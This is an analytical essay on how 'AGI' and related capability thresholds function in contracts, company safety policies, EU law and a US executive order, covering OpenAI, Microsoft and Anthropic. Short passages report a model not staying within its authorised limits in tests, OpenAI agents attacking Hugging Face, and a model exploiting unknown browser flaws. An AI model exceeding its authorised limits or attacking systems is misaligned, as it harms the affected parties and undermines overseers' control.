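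Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor substitute. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular narrow product, while a machine that matched people at everything might earn little if rivals sold equally good ones cheaply. The reported test also referred to systems that could generate the profits, so OpenAI and Microsoft could have argued about whether a system met it before OpenAI had earned the money.

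According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. They didn't publish a definition or name the panel's members. In February 2026 they said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, and two months later they signed a new agreement.

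| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, including models built after AGI | To 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | To 2030, up to a maximum total |
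| OpenAI's service for software developers | Mainly on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any company's cloud |

OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI's annual revenue were $50 billion, disagreeing by one year about when AGI arrived could have been worth $10 billion under the October terms.

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. OpenAI (2026) said only that its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison inferred from this phrase that the clause was no longer in effect. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this at a press briefing in September. He said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

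OpenAI and Microsoft tried a profit figure and then a panel before settling on calendar dates, which fits the view that AGI is too vague for a contract. But they had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI gained the right to sell through other clouds, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and both wanted more predictability. They might have dropped even a clear definition of AGI, because they still couldn't have predicted when it would be met.

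The October agreement also contained a narrower threshold. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone had declared it, the models would be subject to limits on computation, which engineers can measure without deciding what intelligence is.

### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI made another commitment that depends on AGI in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. It suggested a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The aim was to avoid a race that left no time for safety precautions.

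OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met, and all of them are open to interpretation. The trigger is a forecast, so it depends on the definition of AGI as much as any survey does. OpenAI also has to consider the rival's values acceptable. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* reports that Altman said in July 2026 that some of other companies' visions were "quite terrifying". He didn't name the companies, but he presumably would not want to assist them.

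OpenAI could also argue that the promise no longer applies. Brockman said in September that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and if he is right, no rival can do so first. The company can therefore keep competing without clearly breaking the promise, whatever its rivals build.

### Declarations of AGI

Several prominent people declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived, but they meant different things by it. In the spring Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AI had already achieved it. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said the latest models were "as smart as a person", according to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’* (2026), but he didn't expect them to replace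 human jobs. Altman used a different word in July, telling a podcast that we are now "in the singularity".

The biggest dispute followed the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman, who had said in the spring that he was "70 to 80% there", told reporters that people might look back on Astra as the arrival of AGI. He left users to decide whether it qualified and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

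Huang announced again that AGI had arrived. Brockman agreed that the AGI era was beginning, "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Marcus complained that Huang had given no evidence or definition, and compared the announcement to taking over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Marcus also published his own ten-point definition and thought Astra met one or two of its points.

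The evidence for Astra was also mixed by the standard in OpenAI's charter. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests multi-step business processes. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of work from 44 occupations run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. None of these results compares Astra directly with human workers, but they are weak support for the claim that it outperforms people at most paid work.

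Brockman's remark had no official consequences. The contract with Microsoft no longer depended on it, and no regulator had to respond. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, the American government's review of new models is voluntary, and Europe has no check before release. The remark may have influenced customers or investors, but any effect would be hard to separate from that of the model released the same day.

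Some of the people building these systems now dismiss the term. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term", as quoted in natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*. A few days before Astra's launch, he called it "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Amodei wrote in a 2024 essay that he preferred "powerful AI" because AGI had picked up so much hype and science fiction.

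They may be right about the term, but they aren't neutral. A company that has promised AGI for years is harder to hold to the promise if its leaders say the word means nothing. It can still benefit from the publicity when another executive announces that the AGI era has begun.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's threshold for hacking had much clearer effects on the same model, Astra. Its Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. A model reaches the "Critical" cyber level if it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. During testing, it had found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in V8, part of Google's browser.

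The threshold affected Astra before OpenAI was sure that the model had crossed it. Fried reports that the company slowed the release to add safety tests after determining that Astra's hacking abilities could reach the Critical level. Once the model was released, customers could use it for tasks such as formatting a contract or building a game, but OpenAI limited its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

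"Critical" is also somewhat imprecise, since people can disagree about whether a system was "well-protected" and how much guidance a model received. But they know what kind of evidence to look for, and finding an unknown flaw in a widely used browser is strong evidence. OpenAI had also decided in advance that reaching the Critical level would require stronger safeguards, but had attached no such requirement to calling a model AGI.

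### Anthropic's chemical and biological levels

Anthropic's safety policy applies a similar idea to chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 the company put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons. It used classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous answers. It also strengthened its security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

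A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed it. The company also wrote that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

An outsider may find it hard to see how a model can give significant help to well-resourced attackers and still be below CB-2. There may be a good explanation, since helping someone make a known weapon is different from helping them invent a new one. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and interpreted the results.

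### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The companies can also change these policies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such exceptions are understandable if a company fears losing to careless rivals, but they make the safeguards least dependable when competition is strongest.

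A company that says it has built AGI gets attention and perhaps customers, while one that says its model is dangerous has to delay or restrict its release. We should therefore expect companies to declare AGI too early and dangerous capabilities too late. OpenAI's decision to put Astra at the Critical level is some evidence against the second prediction, although calling a model dangerously capable also advertises it.

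Capability levels can miss important problems even when companies apply them honestly. OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, reportedly because the model hadn't consistently stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. That problem concerns the model's behaviour as well as its capabilities. The decision shows that a developer can act on evidence of danger without any new capability threshold.

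### Generality in European law

Pei Wang thought no regulation could fit every definition of AGI, but the European Union's AI Act regulates general systems without using the term. It applies special rules to "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model can meet this definition while being far below human level at most of those tasks.

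Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", they must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

The EU AI Act links systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard moves as AI improves, and nobody has to decide what a human-level machine is. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model meets the standard if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.

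A common estimate of the number of operations is

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the limit. With 17 trillion tokens it needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the limit, although the extra text would hardly change what it can do.

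This test is arbitrary in the way that a speed limit is. Its more serious weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The European Commission can partly correct for this by changing the threshold or by placing a model below it in the category. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

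A big advantage of computation thresholds over both AGI and tests of dangerous capabilities is that a developer can estimate before training begins how much computation a model will use, and so knows which rules to prepare for. The developer also can't change whether a model crosses the threshold by describing it differently.

### "Super intelligence" in American policy

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the US executive branch's official language, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. It covers machine systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, which could include a program that suggests films.

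One of Toner's readers had already seen misleading definitions of "superintelligence", and the word now officially describes systems that have existed for decades. Trump himself seems to use it for something still to come. At the signing, he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Under his order's definition, nobody could win that race because every country with ordinary AI already has superintelligence.

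On the same day, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the process. The monitoring covers hacking and biological and chemical threats, much like the companies' own policies. The accord applies to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", and none of its duties begin when a model becomes superintelligent.

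The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply while checking very different things. The accord may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter warns that regulators or private parties might sue a company that publicly makes these commitments and then breaks them, and that customers might write the commitments into contracts. These effects would come from the promised controls, so they would be the same if the accord had "artificial intelligence" in its title.

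The new term could matter more if Congress defines it. Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition and consider whether it should replace the legal definition of artificial intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* notes that any such change would need an act of Congress. A narrower or broader definition could change which products existing laws cover.

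In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies' disclosures to investors, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details. A binding rule would probably require a formal process, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech. If the rule survived, a company that sells only a spam filter might have to describe it to investors as super intelligence.

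### Whether a declaration of AGI changes anything

Narayanan and Kapoor claimed in May 2025 that declaring AGI would have no practical consequences. This was wrong about at least one business at the time, because OpenAI could reportedly change Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI. Later that year the two companies agreed to have a panel judge whether AGI had been reached, but billions of dollars would still have depended on the panel's decision.

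They could reply that the contract, not AGI, would have caused these effects. Two companies can make payments depend on anything, including the weather, and their choice doesn't show that it is important. This is a good defence of their view that AGI isn't a natural turning point, but a business partner or a government still has to care about an arbitrary trigger if somebody has attached large consequences to it.

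Since April 2026 their claim has held up much better. Huang, Andreessen and Brockman all announced AGI or something close to it, and no known contract, safety policy or law required anyone to respond, partly because OpenAI and Microsoft had just removed the best-known consequence of declaring AGI. If a legislature wrote AGI into a law next year, declarations would become actionable again, and lawyers would probably spend a lot of time on the definition.

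Their claim is also about announcements, and an announcement can be empty even when the system it describes is important. OpenAI restricted Astra because of its hacking abilities, regardless of what Brockman called the model.

OpenAI had attached safeguards to the term "Critical" but not to "AGI", so the clearer definition of "Critical" does not by itself explain why the company restricted Astra. If OpenAI had promised to delay any model it called AGI, Brockman's remark might have delayed Astra, or he might not have made the remark. The company also had other reasons for caution. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, and it might have limited Astra's hacking abilities even without a written threshold.

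A fair comparison would keep the institution and consequences the same and change only the trigger. The contract with Microsoft comes closest, because the same two companies replaced AGI with fixed dates as the trigger. But they also rewrote the rules on exclusivity and payments, so we can't tell even from this case how much of the difference came from the word "AGI".
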